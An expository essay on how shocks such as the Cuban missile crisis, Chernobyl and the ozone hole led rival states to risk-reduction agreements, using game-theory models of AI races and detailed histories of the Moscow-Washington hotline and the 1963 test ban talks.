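# Crises that led rivals to cooperate on risk: Cuba, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and the case of AI

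## Why a shock can lead to either racing or cooperation

Rival states have sometimes agreed on steps to reduce a shared danger without intending to end their rivalry. Several of the best-known agreements came soon after a nuclear crisis, a reactor accident or an alarming scientific finding. After other shocks, the rivals armed faster. Scholars of international relations have long asked why governments respond one way or the other. The question has had practical relevance for artificial intelligence since September 2026, when the United States and China agreed on a line for alerts about serious AI incidents.

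A *shock* is a sudden crisis, accident or discovery that makes a danger much more visible to governments. Some shocks are *near misses*, events that almost caused a disaster. *Racing* means speeding up one's own programme out of fear that a rival is ahead or about to be. A *risk-reduction agreement* between rivals lowers a danger to both without ending their rivalry, so a peace settlement or an alliance does not count.

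Three episodes are the standard examples of shocks that led to agreement. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. By August 1963 they had agreed on a hotline between their capitals and, with Britain, on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and five months later governments adopted the Early Notification Convention, which requires a state to tell others promptly about a nuclear accident that may affect them. In May 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals responsible. They tightened those limits in 1990 and 1992.

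Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957, is the familiar example of a shock that led to racing. Americans took it as a sign that they had fallen behind in rocketry, and the United States sped up its missile and space programmes.

A government that has just come close to disaster has good reason to cooperate with its rival to make another crisis less likely, and equally good reason to build up its strength in case one comes. After the Cuban missile crisis, Moscow signed the 1963 agreements but also kept building missiles for years.

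### The security dilemma

The case for arming faster starts from the fact that no authority above states can enforce their promises. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave the standard definition of the security dilemma, which is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours, but states seldom have such harmless options. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough for that could also raid coasts and isolate colonies. Germans before the First World War knew that the British navy could cut off their trade and colonies, and when Germany built a battle fleet, British ministers saw it as a weapon aimed at them.

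Rivals can end up racing even if none of them wants a war. A government that believes its own intentions are obviously peaceful will misread a rival's countermeasures as proof of aggression, which makes the race worse. Leaders who sincerely want restraint also cannot bind their successors.

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends mostly on what happens to a state that holds back while its rival does not. His example is the American debate over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides disagreed about how dangerous a Soviet lead would be. Opponents of the programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive one, while supporters thought it would mean near-certain catastrophe.

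### Two small games

Game theorists use tables like the one below to analyse this kind of choice. Two states each decide once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to restrain a dangerous programme or to race. The first number in each cell is State A's payoff and the second is State B's, and higher is better. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses these numbers to set out a view of AI competition that it later rejects.

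| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 2 by racing. So A should race whatever B does, and B, whose position is the same, should race too. They end up with 2 each although 3 each was on offer. A promise to restrain does not help, since each side would gain by breaking it. (Rivals who expect to meet the same choice again and again have further reasons to hold back, which a one-shot game leaves out.)

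A shock might persuade both governments that racing carries a danger neither had accounted for, and that it harms both if either one races. In this example, the danger lowers both payoffs by 2 in every cell where at least one government races.

| Assurance game (stag hunt) | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B restrains, A's best reply is now to restrain too, because that gets it 3 and racing gets it only 2. If B races, A still does better by racing, which gets it 0 instead of −2. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both states prefer the first. The name "stag hunt" comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but who may each run after a rabbit for fear that another will do so first.

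The switch comes when the shared cost passes 1, the amount a state gained by racing alone in the first table. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derived a more general form of this condition in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, racing alone raises a country's chance of finishing first above one half. The temptation to race is that increase multiplied by the difference between the prizes for first and second place. If racing raises the chance from 50 to 70 percent and the prizes are worth 10 and 2, the temptation is 1.6. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is below 1.6 and an assurance game if it is higher.

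A shock that makes mutual racing look worse does not always favour restraint. If only the payoff for mutual racing in the first table falls, from 2 to −1, a state facing a racer would rather give way (0 instead of −1), but a state facing restraint would still rather race (4 instead of 3). Jervis pointed out that this is Chicken, the game in which each side tries to convince the other that it will never give way, so such a shock invites threats and brinkmanship. A shock produces an assurance game only if it also makes racing alone more dangerous.

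Even then, A needs confidence that B will also show restraint. If A thinks B will do so with probability p, restraint in the second table is worth 3p − 2(1 − p) to A, and racing is worth 2p. Restraint is better only when p is above two thirds. If the shared danger rises from 2 to 5, this threshold falls to one third.

But a shock can also convince a government that coming second would be a disaster. If the danger stays at 2 but the payoff for restraining alone falls from −2 to −8, mutual restraint is still stable and still best for both, but A must now be almost 90 percent sure that B will hold back. A government that thinks its rival is 80 percent likely to hold back would restrain under the payoffs in the second table but race under these. The numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect does not depend on them. Fear of the shared danger lowers the trust that restraint requires,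 while fear of the rival raises it. Sputnik mostly drew attention to the rival, whereas the ozone hole drew attention to the shared danger.

### What the models of AI races add

Much of the recent argument about AI is over which of the two tables applies. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma, because superintelligence would be so dangerous to whoever built it. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, works out how much danger that takes. If the value of both sides pausing is set at zero, racing alone stops being attractive once the chance of catastrophe, multiplied by how bad it would be, exceeds the chance of a safe win, multiplied by how good that would be. For someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold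 is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. At ninety-nine times as bad, it is 1 percent. A shock can change a leader's estimate of the chance of catastrophe or of how bad it would be compared with winning, but the leader's best choice stays the same unless the estimated chance crosses the threshold.

Two rivals may not reach the point where pausing is the better choice at the same time. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a range of conditions in which the leading state does best to pause while the trailing state does best to race, because it sees a chance to overtake. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar result from an experimental game. The game's payoffs also show how rivals can start with no common interest in restraint. Two reckless players each earn more per round than two careful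 ones, and both would do better by being careful only if the risk of losing all their earnings exceeds about 13 percent.

The models differ on whether enough fear can rule out racing. In Abraham and colleagues' model it cannot, because a country that expects its rival to race will always want to race too, however great the shared harm. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that can change speed at any moment and see what the other is doing. They found that only racing is stable at low risk, either pattern is possible at intermediate risk, and only restraint is stable at high risk. A firm in their model can stop and count on its rival's wish to avoid disaster. They suggest that the results might extend to the United States and China. That seems optimistic, because states keep a good deal secret, and Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is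 harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a time.

### When a near miss reassures

All of these payoffs are beliefs, and the models assume that a frightening event raises a leader's estimate of the danger. With near misses, that is far from certain. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur then underestimate the hazard and take more risks. It matters whether they credit good work or luck. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, written for workplace-safety professionals, describes the researchers' distinction between a "resilient" near miss, in which someone's competence prevented the accident, and a "vulnerable" one, in which luck did. These are largely two ways of seeing the same event, and most people lean towards the reassuring one.

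Early accounts of the Cuban crisis, many by insiders, presented it as an American victory won through brilliant crisis management. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023) surveys later research, which describes a dangerous draw that also took last-minute compromise and good luck. A president who believed the early accounts would have had much less reason to want a hotline than one who believed the later research.

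### Did the shock cause the agreement?

A shock may not have caused the agreement that followed it. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argued that where experiments are impossible, there are only two ways to test a claimed cause. Researchers can ask whether the result would still have happened without it, or they can look for similar real cases where it was missing. The first method can become guesswork, and the second can be misleading if the cases also differ in ways nobody noticed.

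Assessing whether a shock led to a treaty requires knowing what governments were already negotiating. Test-ban talks began in 1958, four years before the Cuban crisis, so the crisis cannot have been the source of the idea. Governments had also signed a framework convention on the ozone layer two months before the news of the hole. A change of mood after a shock is weak evidence of its effect. A concession is much better evidence, especially if the government had refused to make it before the shock and documents connect the concession to the shock.

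It is harder to judge what would probably have happened without the shock. King and Zeng (2007) warned in *When Can History Be Our Guide?* that the further an imagined case lies from the available data, the more the answer depends on the analyst's assumptions. The 1963 test-ban talks without the Cuban crisis are a fairly close counterfactual, but a Cold War without nuclear crises is so distant that claims about it are worth little. Even if some treaty was coming anyway, a shock may have brought it forward by two years or changed one of its clauses.

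What rivals do after a shock may also have other explanations, such as a new leader, an approaching election, better instruments for detecting violations, or an industry that has found a substitute product. Some of these may work together with the shock, as in a policy window, a short period when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics coincide. Others would have been enough to produce the same outcome without the shock.

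### The trouble with famous successes

Cuba, Chernobyl and the ozone hole are famous partly because agreements followed them. Anyone who starts from a well-known treaty and looks back for an earlier scare will usually find one, because there were scares in most years of the Cold War.

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how badly studying only successful cases can mislead. Scholars had studied a handful of fast-growing economies, among them South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil, all of which tightly controlled their trade unions. Many concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries alone, repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. In the wider sample it accounted for only 7 percent, and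 the relationship was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries had repressed their unions just as often, but scholars looking for the causes of growth had not studied them. Geddes added that such a simple test could not disprove the theory.

Studying only shocks that led to agreements risks the same error. Even if all three agreements had a finished draft ready before the shock, the same may be true of many shocks that produced no agreement. Collier and Mahoney argue in *Insights and Pitfalls* that selection bias should worry even researchers who do not care whether their findings generalise. The remedy is to study failures as well. Geddes gave the sociologist Theda Skocpol some credit for comparing the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions with countries where no revolution occurred. For shocks, this means including cases where rivals signed little or nothing afterwards. These are harder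 to find because there is no treaty to look up.

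## 1962 to 1963: the Cuban Missile Crisis and the Moscow-Washington hotline

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union secretly began installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, within range of much of the United States. President John F. Kennedy learned of them on 16 October, and on 22 October he announced a naval blockade of the island, which he called a quarantine. On 28 October the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey. Eight months later the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals. In *Nuclear Hotlines*, Miller (2020) calls this the two countries' first bilateral arms control agreement.

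### Terms by telegraph, radio and bicycle

During the crisis Moscow and Washington had no way to exchange messages that was both fast and private. On 26 October Khrushchev wrote a long letter offering a settlement, and a messenger brought it to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. (9:43 a.m. in Washington). Embassy staff had to translate it before they could telegraph it home. According to the State Department's note on *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), the text went to the White House at 9:15 that evening, eleven and a half hours after delivery.

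By the next morning Khrushchev wanted different terms. His son Sergei described the Kremlin's side in American Heritage's *How My Father and President Kennedy Saved The World* (2002). A Soviet agent had picked up talk from an American reporter that an invasion of Cuba was about to begin, so Khrushchev hurriedly cut from his draft a demand that the United States take its missiles out of Turkey and Italy. On 27 October he learned that the Americans had put the invasion off, and he regretted his haste. He knew that the telegraph office was running late, so he sent a tougher letter by radio, restoring the demand. He hoped it would overtake the first letter, but it arrived second. American officials now had two contradictory offers, and some wondered whether a coup had removed Khrushchev.

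Sergei Khrushchev is not an ideal witness, because he was defending his father's reputation, but nobody disputes that the two letters arrived in that order. He also wrote that on 24 October Soviet ships came within half an hour of setting off a nuclear war at the blockade line. Unredacted's *Document Friday the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2010), a post on the National Security Archive's blog, cites newer evidence that the ships turned back while still more than 500 nautical miles away. The post also describes how Kennedy misread an angry letter Khrushchev sent him about the blockade that day. Kennedy concluded that the ships were coming through, but Khrushchev had already ordered them to turn round.

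Radio was fast, but the whole world could listen, and leaders find it harder to soften terms they have stated in public. Private messages took much longer. On the evening of 27 October the president's brother, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, gave the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, the assurance about Turkey. Dobrynin had no direct line to Moscow. *The Secret Deal*, a popular history page from Awesome Stories, describes how he had to call Western Union, which sent a bicycle messenger to collect the telegram.

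That telegram reached Moscow while the Soviet leaders were meeting. Khrushchev's aide Oleg Troyanovsky recalled in an interview kept at George Washington University that an official read it to him over the telephone, and that he read his notes aloud to the meeting. He thought the telegram was the last thing that persuaded the leaders to accept Kennedy's terms.

Those at the same meeting also heard a mistaken report that Kennedy would speak on television at five o'clock, and they expected him to announce an invasion. American television was only going to repeat his speech of 22 October. Khrushchev dictated his acceptance at once, and an official raced to the radio station to get it on the air before the supposed speech. Kennedy answered the broadcast publicly before the official text had reached him.

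### The incidents of 27 October

Slow letters frightened the two leaders, and so did the events of 27 October, when their forces came into contact in three places although neither leader had ordered any of these encounters.

A Soviet air-defence battery shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. By Sergei Khrushchev's account in American Heritage, the crew had just switched on its radar for a first test. The officers could not find the commander of Soviet forces on the island, and the plane would be out of range in two minutes, so a deputy gave the order to fire. Moscow had authorised its troops to fire in case of a mass attack but had not expressly forbidden them to shoot at single planes. Kennedy rejected a proposal for an immediate strike on the Soviet batteries because he wanted to know whether Moscow had intended to shoot down the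 plane. Nikita Khrushchev later said that he understood at that moment that the missiles had to be removed.

Another U-2 took off from Alaska to collect air samples that might hold traces of Soviet nuclear tests. Its pilot lost his way near the North Pole and flew over the Chukotka Peninsula in far eastern Siberia. Soviet fighters went up to intercept him, and American fighters carrying nuclear-armed missiles went up to escort him home.

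In the Atlantic, American destroyers dropped small depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. One officer on board recalled decades later that the captain, out of contact with Moscow and unsure whether war had begun, ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. The officer said that Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer, helped to calm the captain. Other Soviet submariners have doubted that B-59 came so close to firing it.

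A direct line between Kennedy and Khrushchev would not have prevented any of these incidents. Moscow could not reach B-59 under water, and a deputy commander with two minutes to decide would not have waited for a call between heads of government. But a line could have helped afterwards. Kennedy could have asked whether Khrushchev had ordered the attack on Anderson's plane, although he would have had to decide whether to believe the answer. The flight over Chukotka is the clearest case for a line, because the Americans had an innocent explanation and good reason to give it quickly.

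### What the two leaders wrote

Khrushchev was already worried about losing control before the incidents of 27 October. In his letter to Kennedy the day before, he wrote that if war broke out "it would not be in our power to stop it". He compared the two of them to men pulling on the ends of a knotted rope, who would tighten the knot until neither could untie it.

Two days later, Khrushchev gave a concrete example in his *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962*, the same message that accepted the settlement. He complained about the plane over Chukotka. With everything at combat readiness, he wrote, it could be "easily taken for a nuclear bomber", and that might have pushed the Soviet Union to "a fateful step". In the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), Kennedy explained the pilot's mistake, expressed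 regret and promised precautions. He also wrote that both men had known that events were close to becoming "unmanageable".

Kennedy and Khrushchev wrote to each other as if they had nearly failed to manage the crisis, even though both had an interest in looking composed. Early American histories, by contrast, credited the outcome to brilliant management.

The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the letters of 28 October records that Khrushchev proposed to continue talks on banning nuclear weapons, and that Kennedy gave priority to stopping their spread and banning nuclear tests. Neither asked for a better line of communication in the letters, so the evidence that the crisis led to the hotline has to come from the following months.

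### A proposal that had waited four years

The idea of a direct link dates from 1958. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, trace it to the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied bargaining between nuclear powers, and to Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine *Parade*. Gorkin campaigned for the link and in 1960 proposed it to Khrushchev and to Kennedy, then a presidential candidate. Both expressed interest. Secretary of State Dean Rusk advised Kennedy to propose a telephone line at the Vienna summit of June 1961, but the Americans did not raise it there. The State Department reconsidered the idea after a crisis over Berlin that summer. In April 1962 the United States formally proposed a link at the disarmament conference in Geneva, and the Soviet Union soon included one in its own draft treaty.

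Both governments had proposed a communications link before the missile crisis began, but the talks stalled. One reason was that both proposals were part of plans for general disarmament, on which the two sides were nowhere near agreement. Electrospaces (2012), a website about government communications, reports that there was also resistance in Washington, where military officers and diplomats disliked the idea of a president talking to the Russians behind their backs.

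On 12 December 1962, after the crisis, the United States submitted a working paper to the Geneva conference on reducing the risk of war by accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. According to Miller, the United States warned in the paper that in a crisis "sudden and unexplained changes in the military situation" could provoke a rapid and disproportionate response. It proposed a direct communications link between Moscow and Washington, along with other measures such as advance notice of large military movements. On 5 April 1963 the Soviet Union accepted the link but not the other measures. The acceptance surprised officials in Washington, who attributed it to the Cuban crisis. In a speech on 10 June, Kennedy defended the link as a way to avoid "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings", and the two sides signed the agreement on 20 June.

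The hotline is a clear case of a *ready-made proposal*, meaning a draft, plan or institution that exists before a shock and can be adopted quickly by governments after it. The idea predated the crisis, and Khrushchev had said more than once that he liked it, so the Soviet acceptance was not a complete reversal. After the crisis, both governments became willing to agree on the link alone. The surprise in Washington is good evidence that this willingness was new. Without the crisis, the two countries might well have set up a line later in the 1960s, as France and Britain did with Moscow in 1966 and 1967, although France and Britain had the American example to copy. The two countries seem less likely to have done so by the summer of 1963.

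### How the line worked

The agreement is mostly technical, and its main text is three short paragraphs in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963). The link was "for use in time of emergency". Each government had to keep its own end working and make sure that any message from the other side's leader reached its own leader promptly. The agreement did not require either government to send messages or reply to them.

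The two governments chose teletype, which prints at one end a message typed at the other, rather than the red telephone usually shown in films. American officials had first thought of a telephone but, Simon and Simon explain, came to fear hasty decisions, emotional outbursts, clumsy phrasing and mistranslation. A printed text gave both leaders time to consult advisers and think about their words.

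Each side wrote in its own language, so the receiving government could use its own translators and check the original if a phrase looked odd. Each capital therefore needed teleprinters with the other's alphabet. The Soviet Union gave the United States four sets of Russian machines and received four sets of English ones. Both sides included a year's spare parts, and neither paid. Crypto Museum dates the arrival of a Soviet machine, built in East Germany, to 26 August 1963. It went to the Pentagon, the American end of the line.

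Messages travelled by cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier in Morocco was the backup, according to the official summary reproduced by Aerospace Corporation (2021). Both circuits could carry traffic in both directions at once, and the terminals had to be able to switch quickly from cable to radio.

The two sides also had to keep the messages secret from everyone else without showing each other how they protected their own secrets. They used one-time tape. A teleprinter of the period represented each character as five binary digits. A paper tape held a long series of random digits, and the machine added them to the message one by one without carrying, so that 1 plus 1 gives 0. If the character is 10110 and the next five digits on the tape are 01100, the machine sends 11010. The receiver adds 01100 again from an identical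 tape and gets back 10110. Someone who intercepts 11010 learns nothing about the character, because any character could produce 11010 with the right five tape digits. No amount of computing can break the code as long as the digits are truly random and nobody uses a tape twice.

The hotline's encryption method, the one-time tape, suited rivals because it was already well known, so neither government revealed any secrets by using it. Each country made the tapes for the messages it would send. The United States gave copies of its tapes to the Soviet embassy in Washington, and the Soviet Union gave copies of its tapes to the American embassy in Moscow. The two governments would have had trouble using the system only if someone had stopped these deliveries.

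The line went into service on 30 August 1963. The Americans first sent the typists' test sentence about the quick brown fox, which uses every letter of the English alphabet, and the Soviet operators replied with a poetic description of the sun setting over Moscow. Operators then tested the line every hour, day and night, taking turns to send. Without these tests, a line that leaders might need once in several years could have failed without anyone noticing. In the American Presidency Project's *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow* (1963), the White House called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward". That description seems about right, since the agreement did not reduce the number of weapons or stop either side from building more.

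### The Six-Day War

For almost four years the operators sent little but tests. The first message of substance came on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel, which the United States supported, and Egypt, Syria and Jordan. Egypt and Syria were Soviet allies. At 7:57 a.m. the secretary of defence told President Lyndon Johnson that the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, was on the line. Johnson's reply went out at 8:57, according to the archive record for *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM*. In 1962 Khrushchev's letter alone had taken more than eleven hours to reach the White House. The two leaders had exchanged 20 messages by 10 June, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on that week.

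Speed was therefore no longer the problem. Simon and Simon examined whether each Soviet message had served the purpose of the 1963 agreement and found mixed results.

Neither side used the hotline in the weeks before the war, when a warning or a joint appeal might have helped most. On 12 May Moscow passed Egypt a false report that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt then moved its forces into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. On 28 May Johnson asked Kosygin, through ordinary channels, to act in parallel with him to prevent a war, but got no answer. Simon and Simon fault the Soviets for not using the hotline, but Johnson did not use it either.

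Simon and Simon also suspect that Moscow wrote Kosygin's message of 5 June before the fighting began. The message was vague and unhurried, and he mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been in the war for hours. Kosygin had also inspected the machine beforehand and remarked that he might need it soon. On this reading, he was stalling because he expected his allies to win. They concede that he may not have known how far the war had spread.

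The hotline worked better once both governments wanted the fighting to stop. Arab leaders were claiming that American aircraft had taken part in the attack on Egypt, and the Soviet press repeated the charge. Washington had complained through diplomats without effect. On 6 June Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline to check for himself, since "you know where our carriers are". Moscow asked its ships in the Mediterranean, which confirmed that American planes had not taken part, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet press. But Kosygin never told Johnson what the ships had reported, and American officials kept rebutting the charge after Moscow had privately dropped it.

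On 8 June 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, apparently by mistake, and the United States sent aircraft from its carriers towards the scene. Soviet observers could have mistaken the flights for the start of an American intervention, a danger that the American working paper of December 1962 had described almost exactly. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin what had happened and why the planes were in the air. Kosygin, who had not heard of the attack, passed the explanation on to Egypt and told Johnson that he had done so.

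Two days later Kosygin used the line to send Johnson an ultimatum. Israeli troops were advancing in Syria, and he warned that unless they stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take its own measures, "including military" ones. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, later summed up the message as "if you want war, you will get war". Miller concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at this critical moment. Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast, but in his replies he made no threats and reported that Israel was about to stop. The two leaders exchanged six messages in just over three hours, Kosygin confirmed that he had been in touch with Damascus, and the fighting ended. By then Israel had taken the Golan Heights and had less reason to go on. Simon and Simon give most of the credit to calm decisions in Washington.

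The war also showed that leaders could now exchange messages faster than their own governments could keep up, a problem the hotline's designers had not foreseen. On 6 June ten hours passed between the Soviet leadership's decision on a message and its transmission, while the Soviet delegate at the United Nations waited for instructions. On 10 June a Soviet intelligence officer had lunch with an American official to find out how the United States would respond if Moscow intervened. The answer would have been useful, but the crisis ended before the officer could report it. If the leaders had been communicating by letter, they would have had that answer before they decided.

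### Later crises and newer channels

Simon and Simon count eleven known episodes in which one side or the other used the line during the Cold War. The next was in 1971, when India and Pakistan went to war. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, wrote in his memoirs that the Americans sent a hotline message to Moscow "to keep up the pressure". Both governments used the line again during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, President Jimmy Carter used it, by his own account, for the toughest message of his presidency. These later messages were often threats or protests. Any judgment of them relies heavily on memoirs, however, because the messages that scholars can easily read come almost entirely from 1967.

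Both governments thought the line was worth keeping. In September 1971 they agreed to add satellite circuits. The *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America* and the Soviet Union (Federation of American Scientists) required the old circuits to stay in use until both sides were satisfied with the new ones. A separate agreement signed the same day committed them to use the hotline to notify each other of events, such as missile launches, that the other side might misread. The satellite link opened in January 1978. Fax machines, added in the mid-1980s, let the two governments send maps and drawings, and they added email in 2008. *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013), updated in May 2025, describes the line as still in use.

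A bigger change came in 1987, when the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Two years earlier, the negotiation scholar William Ury had proposed a joint crisis centre staffed by both countries. The governments settled for one centre in each capital, linked to the other and staffed around the clock. Officials below the level of head of state ran the centres, and most of the messages they exchanged were routine notices about tests, movements and inspections, which later arms control treaties required. Electrospaces says the American centre, in the State Department, later opened links to Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and from 2013 also exchanged information with Russia about cybersecurity risks.

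The routine work matters because it gives both sides practice. When a president opens the hotline, the other side knows he has already decided that something is badly wrong, but staff who send notices every week can ask a question without alarming anyone. They also notice when an expected message fails to arrive. The busiest lines of recent years have been working-level ones. During the war in Syria, American and Russian officers used theirs as many as ten or twelve times a day to keep their aircraft apart, according to a press report that Miller cites.

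Schelling was still disappointed. In 1984 he wrote that he and others had thought of the hotline as a first step towards many more preparations for crises, but few had followed. The centres came three years later, but it is difficult to credit them to the missile crisis, which had ended a quarter of a century earlier.

### When the other side does not answer

Critics of hotlines usually object that they work only if the other side wants to talk. Miller quotes a Chatham House study which concluded that both sides must "trust the person on the other end" to want the crisis resolved. Much evidence supports this. North Korea has repeatedly cut its line to South Korea at times of tension, which SpaceWar points out the line is supposed to ease. India and China announced a hotline in 2010 and were still arguing over the details years later. Chinese officers have left American calls on military lines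 unanswered. A faster machine would not have helped in May 1967 either, because Johnson's appeal reached Moscow with a week to spare.

Defenders of the hotline can point to the *Liberty*, but even in that case the benefit is uncertain. Washington also informed Moscow through the two embassies that day, so the explanation might have arrived in time without the hotline. Nobody can name a war that the hotline prevented, but that is weaker evidence against it than it may seem, because a misunderstanding cleared up in an hour leaves little for historians to find.

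Taylor and Bean (2022) argue in *Close Calls* that official accounts of hotlines mix several competing ideas of what communication does. In an assurance game, where the obstacle is doubt about the other side, a prompt and credible explanation can be enough to keep both sides from acting. Johnson's message about the *Liberty* worked this way. In a game of Chicken, a direct line just delivers threats sooner, as it did with Kosygin's on 10 June. The hotline served both purposes within two days, depending on whether the sender wanted to reassure or to frighten.

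The line might also fail when leaders needed it most. Schelling hoped it could help them end a nuclear war that neither side had wanted, but a Harvard group warned in 1983 that it might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange".

The hotline cost so little that it was worth having even if it rarely helped. It can do harm, however, if leaders begin to treat it as a substitute for other contact. When Johnson and Kosygin met in New Jersey two weeks after the Six-Day War, Johnson suggested an annual summit. Kosygin declined, saying that Johnson could always reach him on the hotline.

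## 1958 to 1963: the Limited Test Ban Treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, six weeks after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement. The treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The three governments had spent almost five years trying to ban underground explosions as well, and they reached agreement within weeks of giving up on that.

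The demand for a ban came from fear of fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion throws into the air. Between 1953 and 1958 the three countries set off 231 explosions in the atmosphere (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb in the Pacific exploded with almost twice the expected force and showered a Japanese fishing boat with fallout, and one of the crew later died. Scientists worried most about strontium-90, which reaches people through milk and is treated by the body like calcium. By 1959, wheat and milk in the northern United States contained radioactive deposits, according to the JFK Library.

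### A pause without a treaty

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the Americans and British did the same. It had just finished a series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one. President Dwight Eisenhower was angry about the timing but interested in the idea. In August, after the American series, he offered to suspend testing for a year while the three countries negotiated. All three hurried through more tests before the pause began in early November.

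The moratorium rested on parallel announcements, with no treaty or inspectors, and held for almost three years. In the spring of 1960 the negotiators came close to a treaty that would have banned all but small underground tests and temporarily paused those. The leaders still had to settle how long the pause would last and how many inspections each country would allow. They were due to meet in Paris in May, but on 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Soviet territory, which ended the chance of an agreement there.

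A case study by McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, covers the moratorium's last year. In April 1961 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union had probably not cheated, because exposure would have done it too much harm. A month later a White House aide was still warning of "a growing risk of Soviet clandestine testing". McDonnell argues that once both governments stopped believing in a permanent ban, they cared mainly about who would be blamed for the failure. After a bad-tempered summit with Khrushchev in Vienna that June, President Kennedy told congressional leaders that the question was how to break off the talks so that the Soviets "would seem to be responsible". The Soviet Union resumed testing first, on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed two weeks later.

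### Explosions that look like earthquakes

*Verification*, or checking that another party is keeping an agreement, was the main obstacle throughout. An explosion in the open air is hard to hide. Wind carries the debris across borders, where aircraft and ground stations can collect it, and the blast also sends out pressure waves and a burst of radio energy. When an explosion happens deep underground, the rock traps most of the debris. Distant instruments can then detect the explosion only from the shaking of the ground, and a small explosion can shake the ground much as a small earthquake does.

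Scientists from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to 1 kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground tests down to 5 kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb had a force of about 15 kilotons. But American underground tests that autumn produced discouraging data, and in January 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him that the detection threshold for underground tests was nearer 20 kilotons. Edward Teller, the director of one of the American weapons laboratories, added that a country could cheat by muffling an explosion so that less of its energy reached the surrounding rock.

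Burr and Montford explain that the new data were partly wrong because the Air Force office that analyzed them had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists correctly challenged the numbers, but the American work was so secret that several years passed before anyone found the mistake. Meanwhile, the United States had told the Geneva talks that it needed far more than the experts had recommended, and the Soviet delegation called this a diversion.

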